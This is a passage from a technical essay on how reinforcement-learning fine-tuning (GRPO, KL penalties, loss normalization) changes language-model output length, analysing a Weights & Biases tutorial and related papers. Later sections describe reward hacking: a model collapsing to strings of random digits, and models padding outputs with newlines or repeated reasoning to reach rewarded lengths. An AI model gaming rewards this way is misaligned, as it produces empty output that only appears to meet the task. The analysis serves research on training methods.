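Before generating the first token of an answer, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, predicted typical output lengths with an average error of 9.8% on mathematics, 14.9% on code and 17.1% on general instructions. The typical length was a kind of average over 64 outputs for the same prompt, which is easier to predict than the length of a single output. In a separate test on individual outputs, the error was 27% from the prompt alone and 15% when the predictor could also read the output so far. Both the prompt and the output so far contain information about when the model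 will stop. The predicted remaining length rose at tokens such as "wait", "think" and "try", and fell at "therefore" and "clearly".

#### Why moving only the stop token is not enough

This matters because the best policy reweights whole outputs. To do so token by token, it has to favor tokens that lead to well-rewarded lengths later on. If $s$ is the prompt together with the text so far, the best policy chooses the next token with probability

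$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R/\beta} \mid s, y_t\right].$$

In the toy model, only the stop token affects the final factor. In a real model, the first line of a solution can determine whether the solution uses a long method or a short one. A policy that follows the formula would choose the short method at the start. Raising the stop probability everywhere would instead cut the long method off partway through.

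Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared these two approaches without retraining the model. Their method multiplies each candidate token's probability by $e^{b v}$, where $v$ is the predicted value after that token and a positive $b$ favors shorter outputs. The paper prints $b$ as a negative number, which would lengthen outputs under its own definition of the value. The alternative adds the same amount to the stop logit at every token. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model averaged 307 tokens and solved 28.6% of the problems when only the stop logit was changed. With their method, it averaged 306 tokens and solved 45.6%. When it always chose the most probable token, without either method, it averaged 637 tokens and solved 55.8%.

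The comparison is strong evidence against the toy model as a description of good length control. It doesn't show which of the two approaches a length-only reward would teach, because both produce the same lengths and would earn about the same reward. The KL penalty would differ between them, because the reference model almost never stops in the middle of an equation.

The predicted value could also help during training. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so it penalizes "wait" no more for a long output than the words around it. With a predicted value at each token, the optimizer could penalize the tokens that caused the extra length. Zhang, Yang and colleagues set out the mathematics for this but left the training experiments to future work. Their predictor is trained on the outputs of one fixed model, and it may become less accurate once training changes that model.

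#### How far ahead models plan

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that models plan their answers before they begin. They trained small networks to predict features of a model's answer, including its length, from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The predictions correlated strongly with actual length in models trained to follow instructions and more weakly in their base versions. When asked to estimate the length of their answers, most models did little better than chance, so their explicit estimates largely failed to reflect the information in their internal states.

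This is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds, because a request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a network could learn this from the model's representation of the request. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter test, in which the internal representation must both cause a particular later word and shape the text leading up to it. They found such planning in Qwen models on simple tasks. It increased with model size up to 14 billion parameters, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

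Length training may make the internal signal clearer. In *LARFT*, Zhang and colleagues could predict an output's final length by using a probe on the model's state at the output's first token. The predictions were poor in the early layers and improved sharply around layer 10. Their trained models were given a requested length in the prompt, so the probe may partly be reading that number.

If the model's state carries information about length, whether or not that information amounts to a plan, training with a length reward can change the early choices that make an answer long, as well as the stop probability at the end.

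#### Shared weights and noisy updates

The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Raising the stop probability after short factual answers may also raise it in the middle of a proof. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may not be able to represent the best policy. In that case, training finds an approximation, and the prediction about content need not hold exactly.

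Sampling adds noise, because the accidental changes to other tokens don't cancel completely over a finite number of groups.

Even an exact gradient would not preserve the mix of contents during training. In a policy with a separate logit for every possible output, the gradient on the logit of output $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(R(y) - J)$, where $J$ is the average reward. If two equally long outputs have above-average reward, the logit of the more probable one therefore rises faster, and the ratio of their probabilities grows. Without a KL penalty, a run could narrow towards the model's most common answers of the right length, even though the reward never favored them over other answers of that length. The prediction that content stays the same is best treated as a baseline, and departures from it measure what the training procedure added.

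### Length drift that comes from the loss

Length can also change when the reward has no length term, because the original GRPO formula divides each output's contribution by its length. In the toy model, an output with advantage $A$ and length $L$ contributes $\frac{A}{L}\left(1 - \frac{L}{\mu}\right) = \frac{A}{L} - \frac{A}{\mu}$ to the gradient on the stop logit. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the $A/\mu$ terms cancel, and the sign of the average of $A/L$ determines whether the stop logit rises or falls.

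In this made-up group, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Length | Answer | Advantage $A$ | $A \times L$ | $A / L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Wrong | −1 | −50 | −0.020 |
| 200 | Correct | +1 | +200 | +0.005 |
| 200 | Correct | +1 | +200 | +0.005 |
| 1,000 | Wrong | −1 | −1,000 | −0.001 |

Without the division, the sum of $A \times L$ is −650. Longer outputs did worse, so training raises the stop logit and shortens the outputs. With the division, the sum of $A/L$ is −0.011, so training lowers the stop logit and lengthens the outputs. The wrong answer of 1,000 tokens should have pushed hardest toward shorter outputs, but each of its tokens receives only a twentieth of the penalty that each token in the short wrong answer receives.

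Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that divides by a constant and drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with each method. Under standard GRPO, outputs kept getting longer after the reward had largely stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented most of this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Many researchers had taken growing outputs as a sign that models were learning to reason, but this result suggests that some of the growth came from the formula. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

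The problem isn't specific to GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the PPO objective doesn't include it.

According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the drift is towards shorter outputs when accuracy is high and longer ones when it is low. The paper reports only a small effect in GRPO, where correct and wrong outputs roughly balance within a step, and a larger one in GSPO, a variant that limits updates by whole outputs instead of single tokens. Likewise, in the toy model, the expected average of $A/L$ is zero if correctness is unrelated to length. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to list the objects in crowded images, short outputs were more likely to have positive advantages early on, so dividing by length pushed the model towards listing fewer objects.

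#### The dispute over the cause

Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu and colleagues' explanation, objecting that a longer output has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. According to their own theorem, raising the probability of an output's stop token reduces the loss if the output's advantage is positive, and lowering it reduces the loss if the advantage is negative, so wrong answers encourage the model to continue.

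The theorem is correct about the position where that output stopped. However, the model continued at every earlier position, and a negative advantage makes continuing there less likely too. If all positions share one stop probability, as in the toy model, a negative advantage on an output longer than the mean raises that probability overall. Which effect is larger depends on how independently the network sets the stop probability in different contexts.

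They also trained a model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, and found that the loss fell as the outputs grew. But their account is closer to that of Liu and colleagues than the dispute suggests. Their analysis of PPO averages the loss over the output's tokens, so longer outputs benefit from the same kind of division that Liu and colleagues criticize.

#### Choosing another average

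In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a common replacement for the division, which averages over all tokens in a group. This rule weights correct answers in proportion to their average length, and does the same for wrong ones. If wrong answers are on average twice as long as correct ones, the push away from them gets twice the weight. Huang and colleagues call this a bias, but in Liu and colleagues' derivation it is part of the correct gradient, which sums over tokens and so has more terms for longer outputs. Following the correct gradient more closely doesn't guarantee stable training, though, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes gradients noisier.

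Huang and colleagues' remedy averages over tokens separately for outputs with positive advantages and outputs with negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of outputs in each set. In tests with two models and two datasets, it had the highest final accuracy in three of the four combinations, but in two of those three it led by less than a third of a percentage point. Neither of the older rules was consistently better than the other.

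Practical advice still conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a November guide for practitioners, recommends averaging within each output to stop length from creeping up. This averaging divides by the output's length, and Liu and colleagues removed that division for the same purpose. The guide says token averaging spreads a long wrong answer's penalty thinly, but token averaging gives every token in a group the same weight.

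Dividing by output length also affects a length-only reward. Suppose the target is 100 tokens and a group has lengths of 50, 100, 100 and 150. The outputs of 50 and 150 tokens miss the target by the same amount, so each has an advantage of −1, while the other two have +1. Without the division, the pushes on the toy model's stop logit cancel. With it, each token of the 50-token output receives three times the penalty of a token in the 150-token output, and the mean length drifts above the target. When outputs settle slightly too long, the cause may therefore be the division rather than the reward.

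## What two otherwise identical runs can isolate

Output length can change during training because of the reward, the loss formula, the prompts or chance, and a single run can't separate these causes. Comparing two runs that differ only in their reward can separate some of them, because both runs use the same loss formula and prompts. The Weights & Biases tutorial is an unusually clean example because its two reward functions differ in only one number.

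### The 500-against-100 experiment

Both runs started from Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. The prompts came from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts for the model to summarize, and the script loaded the first 10,000 of them. Each run consisted of 500 GRPO steps with a cap of 1,028 tokens. For an output of $L$ tokens and a target of $T$, the reward was

$$R_T = -\frac{(L - T)^2}{1000},$$

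with $T = 500$ in one run and $T = 100$ in the other.

After training, Weights & Biases gave both models the same 50 prompts from the dataset's test split, using greedy decoding and a higher cap of 2,048 tokens. The model with a target of 500 tokens averaged 503.22, and the one with a target of 100 averaged 74.66.

The script sets few options, so most of the setup comes from the defaults of Hugging Face's library. This table lists those defaults, taken from the library's July 2025 documentation, which dates from a few weeks after the tutorial.

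| Setting | Value in both runs | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per step on each GPU | 8 | Script |
| Group size | 8 | Default |
| Updates per batch of outputs | 1 | Default |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | Default |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, falling linearly | Default |
| KL coefficient β | 0 | Default |
| Loss | Average over all tokens in the batch | Default |
| Random seed | 42 | Default |

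Each GPU handles eight outputs per step, and each prompt gets a group of eight outputs, so a GPU handles one prompt per step. Weights & Biases doesn't show how many GPUs the runs used. With one GPU, each run would have used 500 prompts and 4,000 outputs, leaving 95% of the prompts the script had loaded unused. With eight, the totals would be 4,000 prompts and 32,000 outputs.

The value of β is also uncertain. A 2025 forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, gives the default as 0.04, but the value depends on which version of the library Weights & Biases installed. One script ran both trainings, so β was almost certainly the same in both. It affects how far the content of the outputs could drift, but not the comparison of lengths.

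### What the gap establishes

Subtracting one reward from the other shows exactly what differed between the runs:

$$R_{500} - R_{100} = 0.8\,L - 240.$$

The constant cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, so before normalization the run with the target of 500 had the same reward as the other run plus a bonus of 0.8 per token. When every output in a group is between 100 and 500 tokens long, the two rewards rank the outputs in opposite orders.

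The trainer's log should show this opposition too, although in a place where few people would look for it. The forum thread explains that the logged loss can stay at zero while a model is learning, because the normalized advantages in a group sum to zero. That is true when every output has equal weight. With an average over tokens and no KL penalty, the loss at each update is instead

$$-\frac{\sum_i A_i L_i}{\sum_i L_i} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(A, L)}{\text{mean}(L)},$$

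which is the push on the toy model's stop logit from the previous section. A positive loss means that training is shortening the outputs, and a negative loss means that it is lengthening them. If the untrained model's outputs were between 100 and 500 tokens long, the two runs should have started with losses of opposite sign.

Both runs used seed 42, so they drew the same prompts in the same order, and their first groups of outputs may have been identical. If GRPO generally lengthens outputs, or Reddit posts generally lead to short ones, the effect would have been present in both runs and could not easily explain the 429-token gap between them.

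The remaining explanations for the gap are the target and chance. For chance alone to produce a gap this large as a two-standard-deviation event, runs with the same target would have to differ from one another with a standard deviation of about 150 tokens. The longer average would also have to fall, by chance, in the run with the larger target. So the change of target almost certainly accounts for most of the gap, even with only one run for each target. Weights & Biases describes the pair as "isolating the effect of the reward function alone", which is close to right for the difference in length.

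The causes of other differences between the two models are harder to isolate, because the runs had the same number of steps but trained on different amounts of text. Near the end, a group of eight outputs contained about 4,000 tokens in the 500-token run and perhaps 600 to 800 in the other. If the 500-token model wrote worse summaries, the cause could be the length itself, the larger amount of text it trained on, or a larger overall change to the model.

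### What the pair leaves open

The biggest omission is that Weights & Biases reports no average length for the untrained model, so we know how far apart the two runs ended but not how much training changed the average length in either. If the untrained model already averaged 75 tokens on these prompts, the run with the target of 100 had no net effect on average length. The trainer logs the average length every ten steps, and the first entries would give a rough idea of the starting length, but they come from outputs sampled under a lower cap.

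Running the script again wouldn't properly test the role of chance, because the seed would still be 42. The prompts would come in the same order, and the second run could largely repeat the first. More test prompts would give a more precise average for these two trained models, but they wouldn't show how much another training run would differ.

Weights & Biases tells readers to expect control of length "regardless of the prompt content", but every training and test prompt came from TL;DR, so the results don't show whether the model learned to write 500 tokens after any prompt or only after a Reddit post. No one scored the summaries for quality, either. By default the library trims training prompts to their last 512 tokens, so a 500-token "summary" is about as long as the longest post the model could read during training. It is hard to see how an output that long could be a good summary, even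 if it matches the target length.

### Why the short run averaged 75 tokens

The average of 503 looks like a near-perfect hit and the average of 75 looks like a clear miss. One explanation for the miss starts from the spread of output lengths. Suppose that the standard deviation of length is a fixed fraction $c$ of the mean $m$. The average squared miss is then the squared distance between the mean and the target, plus the variance:

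$$\mathbb{E}\left[(L - T)^2\right] = (m - T)^2 + c^2 m^2.$$

Lowering the mean below the target increases the distance but reduces the variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise,

$$m = \frac{T}{1 + c^2}.$$

For a target of 100, a mean of 74.66 requires $c \approx 0.58$, which is plausible for a real model. The toy model has a constant stop probability, so its $c$ is about 1 and the best mean would be 50.

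However, the same $c$ would put the best mean for a target of 500 at about 373. To end near 500, the other run would need almost no spread, since even a $c$ of 0.1 gives 495. The longer outputs may have been that regular, but there is no reason to expect it from the setup. GRPO's normalization further weakens the explanation, because it should make the undershoot smaller than the formula predicts. Groups that contain one very long output favor a shorter mean most strongly, but they also have the largest standard deviation of rewards, and dividing by it reduces their influence.

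A rival explanation is that the test measured something other than what training controlled. Training rewarded sampled outputs, but the test used greedy decoding, which stops at the first point where the stop token is the most probable token. The two methods can give different lengths. For example, a model might write sentences of 25 tokens, stop after the third sentence with probability 55%, and stop after each later sentence with probability 45%. Its sampled outputs would average four sentences, or 100 tokens, which is the target. Under greedy decoding it would always stop after the third sentence, at 75 tokens. If the 55% fell to 45%, the sampled average would rise only to about 106 tokens. Greedy decoding might then never stop, because some other token could be more probable than the stop token at the end of every sentence.

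Greedy decoding could also have made the long run look better than it was. Small models sometimes get stuck in a loop under greedy decoding, and the test capped outputs at 2,048 tokens. The long model's 50 outputs totaled 25,161 tokens. If four of them had looped until the cap, the other 46 would have averaged 369 tokens, close to the 373 that the spread explanation predicts. The average alone can't rule this out, but the script prints the length of every output, so anyone with that printout can check.

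The short run may also have been unfinished. If the untrained model averaged fewer than 75 tokens, training was lengthening its outputs, and the falling learning rate could have stopped the increase before the average reached 100.

Sampling 20 outputs for each of the 50 prompts from the saved short model at temperature 1 would test whether spread or greedy decoding is the cause, without any new training. If spread is the cause, the sampled outputs should also average about 75 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 43; if greedy decoding is, they should average close to 100. An average in between, such as 88, would suggest that both contributed. Testing the untrained model in the same way would show whether the run's average length could have been rising during training.

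### When a random reward improves a model

Both rewards in the tutorial carried information about length, so neither run shows what the same training would have done with a reward that carried no information. Experiments on mathematics have shown that training with such a reward can have surprising results.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and changed only what earned the reward between runs. The model solved 49.4% of MATH500 problems before this training. The table shows how much its accuracy rose.

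| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Comparing the run that rewarded correct answers with the run that rewarded answers by coin toss suggests that 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained came from the reward for correctness. Without that comparison, a researcher would probably attribute all 29.1 points to it. Accuracy also rose in the run that rewarded wrong answers, which is stronger evidence that such gains can occur without a reward for correctness.

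Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, although it couldn't run it. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with the coin-toss reward eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and this alone raised its accuracy by 15 points. The format reward for using the required box stopped helping when they gave it only to answers without Python.

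Shao and colleagues attribute the tendency of random rewards to favor code to the clip, a part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move while the trainer makes several updates from the same batch of outputs. With a typical limit of 20%, the optimizer stops raising a token that began at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. A token that began at 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108%. Random rewards push each token up about as often as down, but the upper limit restrains only the less common ones. Over many updates, this asymmetry can strengthen the model's existing tendencies. When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, the steady gain disappeared, and results rose or fell by chance depending on the seed.

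#### The dispute over the explanation

The gains depended heavily on the model. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same uninformative rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model. It attributes the contrast to contamination, meaning that the Qwen model had seen the test problems during its original training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a new benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

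Shao and colleagues' own results give some support to the contamination explanation. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems are newer than the models, rewards for anything other than correctness changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) challenges both explanations. It argues that the clipping bias is too small to act as a training signal, and that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. It also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen can't explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes the starting model and the prompt more. In one experiment, two starting models were trained on the same outputs with the same random rewards,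 and one changed more than the other. In another, the prompts were strings of random tokens, and the effect of training depended on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came with them.

The studies use different models, prompts and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. The cause matters less for the design of a length experiment than the fact that training with an uninformative reward can change a model's style a great deal. Answers with code and answers in plain prose probably differ in length, so a training run could change the average length by making one style more common, even if its reward had nothing to do with length.

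Clipping can't have done this in the tutorial if Weights & Biases used the default settings, which make one update per batch. The policy being updated is then the same one that produced the outputs, so its probabilities haven't moved and clipping has no effect. Under these conditions, a coin-toss reward would have an expected gradient of zero, and any change in length would be a random walk. A run with that reward would therefore be a good measure of noise.

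### A stronger comparison

The remaining questions call for extra comparisons, most of them cheap for a model of this size.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The untrained model on the same test | How far did each run move the length? |
| Both targets with several seeds | How large a difference can chance produce? |
| Length rewards shuffled within each group | What does training do when the reward carries no information? |
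| The reward with its sign reversed | Does length follow the direction of the reward? |
| A range of targets | Does length track the target, and where does it stop doing so? |
| Versions of the models with equal KL divergence from the reference model | Do other differences come from the length target or from the amount of change? |
| Prompts unrelated to summarization | Did the model learn a length for everything or only for Reddit posts? |

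#### The untrained baseline

This comparison comes first because it needs no training and because researchers often get it wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported an accuracy for the untrained model that was well below those in official releases or standardized tests. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the untrained model under a proper evaluation. Chandak and colleagues suggest causes such as unsuitable sampling temperatures, different limits on output length, and programs that failed to find the answer in the output.

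Small changes to the prompt can affect accuracy as much as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the random-reward experiments, describes a meaningless prompt that raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with coin-toss rewards did. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the untrained Qwen models were much less accurate when they received prompts in the official chat format.

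A length baseline has the same weaknesses. The tutorial's test gives the model plain text, without the markers of a chat turn, so the untrained model must receive plain text too. The cap on output length must also be the same for every model. If 2% of the untrained model's outputs never stop, raising the cap from 1,028 to 2,048 tokens adds about 20 tokens to its average. Reporting the median and the share of truncated outputs with the mean would reveal such cases. Because greedy decoding and sampling can give different results, every model should be tested with both.

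#### Several seeds

The best design is to train one model toward each target with every seed and take the difference within each pair. Suppose five seeds gave gaps of 410, 455, 390, 430 and 440 tokens. The mean would be 425 and the standard deviation 25.5, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 425 ± 32. Five pairs are more than enough for a gap this large, and three would probably do.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more pairs of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ when the paired differences have a standard deviation $s$, an experimenter needs roughly $8\,(s/\delta)^2$ pairs. If the long and short models differed by 2 points on some quality score, and the differences had a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the experimenter would need about 18 pairs. A handful of runs can therefore be enough to show whether a length reward changes length,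 but too few to show whether it slightly damages quality. Finding no difference in quality with three seeds would be weak evidence that there is none.

#### Random and reversed rewards

The simplest placebo is a coin toss for each output, as in *Spurious Rewards*, but shuffling suits a length experiment better. The program computes the usual length rewards for a group, then assigns them to the group's outputs in random order. The advantages are the same sizes as in a real step, but which output gets which advantage no longer depends on length. Several shuffled runs would show how far the average length drifts when the rewards don't favor any length. If it often drifted by 25 tokens, that drift would be enough to explain the undershoot at 100.

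An experimenter who makes several updates per batch should use the same setting for the placebo, because clipping can then affect the updates. If the shuffled runs all drifted in the same direction, that would suggest a bias in the training procedure.

Reversing the sign of the reward is a stronger test. The first update should push the length in the opposite direction. If the length moved the same way under both signs, something other than the reward would be moving it. Later the runs stop mirroring each other, because the reversed reward, like the faulty quick-start example, drives the model towards one end of the range.

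#### A range of targets

Runs with only two targets can't show how output length varies between or beyond those targets. A straight line through the tutorial's two results has a slope of 1.07 and predicts roughly zero tokens for a target of 30, which is implausible. Runs with targets such as 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 800 would show the curve.

They would also retest the explanations for the undershoot. If the spread ratio stays at 0.58, the average length should be about three quarters of the target at every target: 37 tokens for 50, 149 for 200 and 597 for 800. If greedy decoding is responsible, the greedy averages should scatter irregularly around the sampled ones. Whatever the explanation, the curve should flatten near the cap of 1,028 tokens, because outputs there can't overshoot by much. The same design works for length penalties combined with a reward for correct answers, and the section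 on those penalties covers a matched sweep from 2026.

#### Equal distance from the reference model

If the long model wrote worse summaries than the short one, its length target may have caused the problem, or training may have changed the long model more. In the toy model, making outputs five times as long requires about three times as much KL divergence as cutting them to a fifth, so two runs of 500 steps may end at different distances from the reference model.

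To separate the two, an experimenter can save each model every 50 steps, measure its divergence from the reference model, and compare saved versions with similar divergence. The tutorial's script would need changes because it saves only the final models. Hugging Face's trainer logs the divergence only when β is above zero, so a separate program has to compute it at β = 0.

Matching models by divergence requires choosing between the average per token and the total per output. At 0.005 nats per token, an output of 500 tokens accumulates 2.5 nats and one of 75 tokens less than 0.4. The KL-penalized objective uses the total, while the average per token better indicates how unusual any one passage is. The versions with equal divergence may not have reached their target lengths yet, so this comparison supplements the one between the finished models. It is most useful for questions about content,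 including those in a study, covered in the section on quality, that used PPO with a reward for length alone.

#### Other prompts and other models

Testing the two saved models on other prompts would show whether the tutorial's claim about prompt content holds. Useful prompts include questions with one-word answers, arithmetic, programming tasks and requests that specify a length. The test should use the chat format as well as plain text, because anyone who deployed the model would probably use chat. If the short model averaged 75 tokens on Reddit posts but 300 on programming tasks, it would have learned something about summaries but little about length in general.

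Shao and colleagues' main practical advice is to repeat such experiments on different model families, because results on Qwen models have often failed to carry over. The effect on length is more likely to carry over than the gains in mathematics, because every language model of this kind has a stop token and the reward acts on it directly. Other changes that accompany the change in length may well depend on how a particular model behaves before training, and the only way to find out is to test a second family.

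## How runs go wrong: collapse, padding and miscounting

The two runs in the Weights & Biases tutorial ended with roughly the right average lengths, but a very similar script failed completely in Mukherjee's *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*. Mukherjee used the same library and Reddit posts to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model three times as large as the tutorial's, to write 20-character summaries. Within the first 1% of the dataset, the model was answering every post with random digits that ran to the cap of 256 tokens.

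### Collapse at the cap

The reward was $-|20 - L|$, with $L$ in characters, and the KL coefficient β was 0.001. After the collapse, every output was 256 characters long and earned −236. Because the rewards were identical, all the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty still affected training. In the logs, the average reward and the spread of rewards within groups went flat. The KL divergence first climbed, then fell to about 0.05 and stayed there for the rest of the run.

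Mukherjee doesn't explain in detail how a reward for brevity led to the longest output the cap allowed. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the numbers. The reward was based on length in characters, while the cap was set in tokens. A model can reduce its character count by stopping sooner or by writing shorter tokens. English averages about four characters per token and a digit apparently took one token, so 256 digits have about as many characters as 64 tokens of English. Any summary longer than about 64 tokens therefore earned less than a full window of digits.

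Suppose that a group early in training contained three ordinary summaries and one string of digits.

| Output | Tokens | Characters | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 90 | 360 | −340 | +0.06 |
| Summary | 100 | 400 | −380 | −0.53 |
| Summary | 110 | 440 | −420 | −1.11 |
| Digits, truncated | 256 | 256 | −236 | +1.58 |

The digits have by far the highest advantage, although they are the longest output in tokens and would have ranked last if the reward had counted tokens. The optimizer raises the probability of every digit in the string. Because the string is truncated, it has no stop token to reinforce, and the update makes continuing more likely at every position.

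Explaining why a run gets stuck producing random digits takes less guesswork. A random string of digits has no natural end, so the stop token is probably unlikely at every position. Almost every group would then consist of truncated outputs with equal rewards, as in the toy model with a very low stop probability.

If the conjecture is right, the model must have written some strings of digits before the collapse. Mukherjee's script logged sample outputs, so anyone with the logs could look for them. The average reward and the average number of tokens should also have risen together.

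A collapse can also be unrelated to the reward. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on computers supplied by outside contributors. In preliminary runs, they found that torch.compile, a tool for speeding up the training code, led to a collapse late in training at every model size. A small model trained without it stayed stable for 1,200 steps.

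Mukherjee calls the failure reward hacking, but it was mostly a failure of optimization. Training got stuck at a reward of −236, far from the best available, when a sentence of 100 characters would have earned −80. The collapse still raised the proxy objective if the untrained model's summaries averaged more than 256 characters. If they were shorter, the run failed on both the proxy and the intended objective.

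The final KL value of 0.05 is an average per token, so it adds up to about 13 nats over a 256-token output. That is more than five times what the toy model needs to make its outputs five times as long. The average is probably low because the reference model, after seeing a few dozen digits, also predicts more digits. Most of the string then adds little to the divergence, so KL can fall without the model returning to normal text.

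Mukherjee suggests several remedies but reports no test of them: a larger model, a better prompt, a lower cap, a stronger KL penalty, and a judge model that penalizes incoherent text. Lowering the cap could backfire while the reward counts characters, because with a cap of 20 tokens, a string of 20 digits would earn exactly zero, the highest possible reward. I expect counting tokens to help more, and it needs no extra resources.

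The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with no penalty, with β fixed at 0.001, and with β falling gradually from 0.001 to zero. The falling β worked best. They argue that the penalty prevents early crashes but later holds back learning. Mukherjee's run also started with β at 0.001 but collapsed, so that value does not always prevent collapse. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a stronger penalty delayed collapses in their runs but slowed learning.

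Length can also fall too far. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on medical questions and at first used the soft penalty near the cap. The average output fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465. Some of the shorter answers were badly written or seemed to contain invented facts, and the team replaced the penalty with a different length reward.

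### Padding

A model can also reach a rewarded length by adding text with no content. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts. One reward term gave a point for outputs of 150 to 400 tokens and nothing outside that range. Models that didn't reliably write out their reasoning sometimes padded their outputs with newlines or repeated the same step. This usually happened early in training, and some runs never recovered.

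This term gives a full point to outputs of 150 tokens but nothing to outputs of 149, so a model that normally writes 80 tokens gets no credit for slightly fuller reasoning. The easiest way for it to reach 150 is to add newlines. Sinha and colleagues added a half point from 100 tokens upwards, which rewards a gradual increase, and gave zero reward to outputs with more than five newlines in a row. The half point deals with the cause of the padding, but the newline rule blocks only one kind of filler, and a model could get around it by alternating newlines with another character.

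#### Repetition under the cosine reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found padding under a more carefully designed reward. They wanted a model to be brief when it was right and to think longer when it was wrong. For an output of $L$ tokens with a cap of $C$, their cosine reward moves smoothly from $r_0$ at zero length to $r_L$ at the cap:

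$$R(L) = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{C}\right).$$

$r_0$ is higher than $r_L$ for correct answers, so shorter ones get a larger reward, and lower than $r_L$ for wrong answers, so longer ones get a smaller penalty. An output that reaches the length cap receives a separate penalty.

For example, if the cap is 16,000 tokens and the reward for a wrong answer rises with length from −1 to 0, a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens earns −0.85 and one of 12,000 earns −0.15. On a problem that the model never solves, the reward therefore depends only on length. The extra 8,000 tokens add 0.7 points whether they contain a new approach or repeat the previous paragraph several times.

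Yeo and colleagues saw this happen in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that already wrote long chains of thought. After enough training, it lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The word "alternatively", which they took as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less common. The upward pressure on length was greatest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic.

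To fix this, they penalized repeated n-grams, meaning sequences of $n$ words or tokens that had already occurred in the output. Of two runs that differed only in this penalty, the run with it scored better on the test problems and produced shorter reasoning. The penalty worked best when it was applied to the repeated tokens themselves. A single penalty for the whole output also penalizes the useful tokens that came before the repetition.

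To target the repetition, they used PPO with a separate discount factor for each reward. The discount factor sets how quickly a reward's influence fades for earlier tokens. A quickly fading repetition penalty helped, but when the reward for correctness faded quickly, the model abandoned approaches that didn't produce an answer at once. It therefore wrote "alternatively" more often, and its accuracy fell. A count of that word is hard to interpret on its own, since both a fall and a rise went with worse reasoning.

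Adly and colleagues adopted the cosine reward for their medical model, saw the same tendency to repeat phrases, and added a penalty on repeated three-word sequences. They report no comparison run without the penalty, so this is weaker evidence for the remedy than Yeo and colleagues' pair of runs. The penalty also splits the text into words, so a string of 256 digits without spaces would count as one word and escape it. Counting repeated sequences of tokens would penalize some of the string, but not much if the digits were random, because only about 12% of the three-digit sequences in 256 random digits repeat an earlier one.

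### Unfinished outputs

Longer reasoning is no help if the model runs out of room before giving an answer. Chen and colleagues tested a reward that adds the output's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to a score for correctness:

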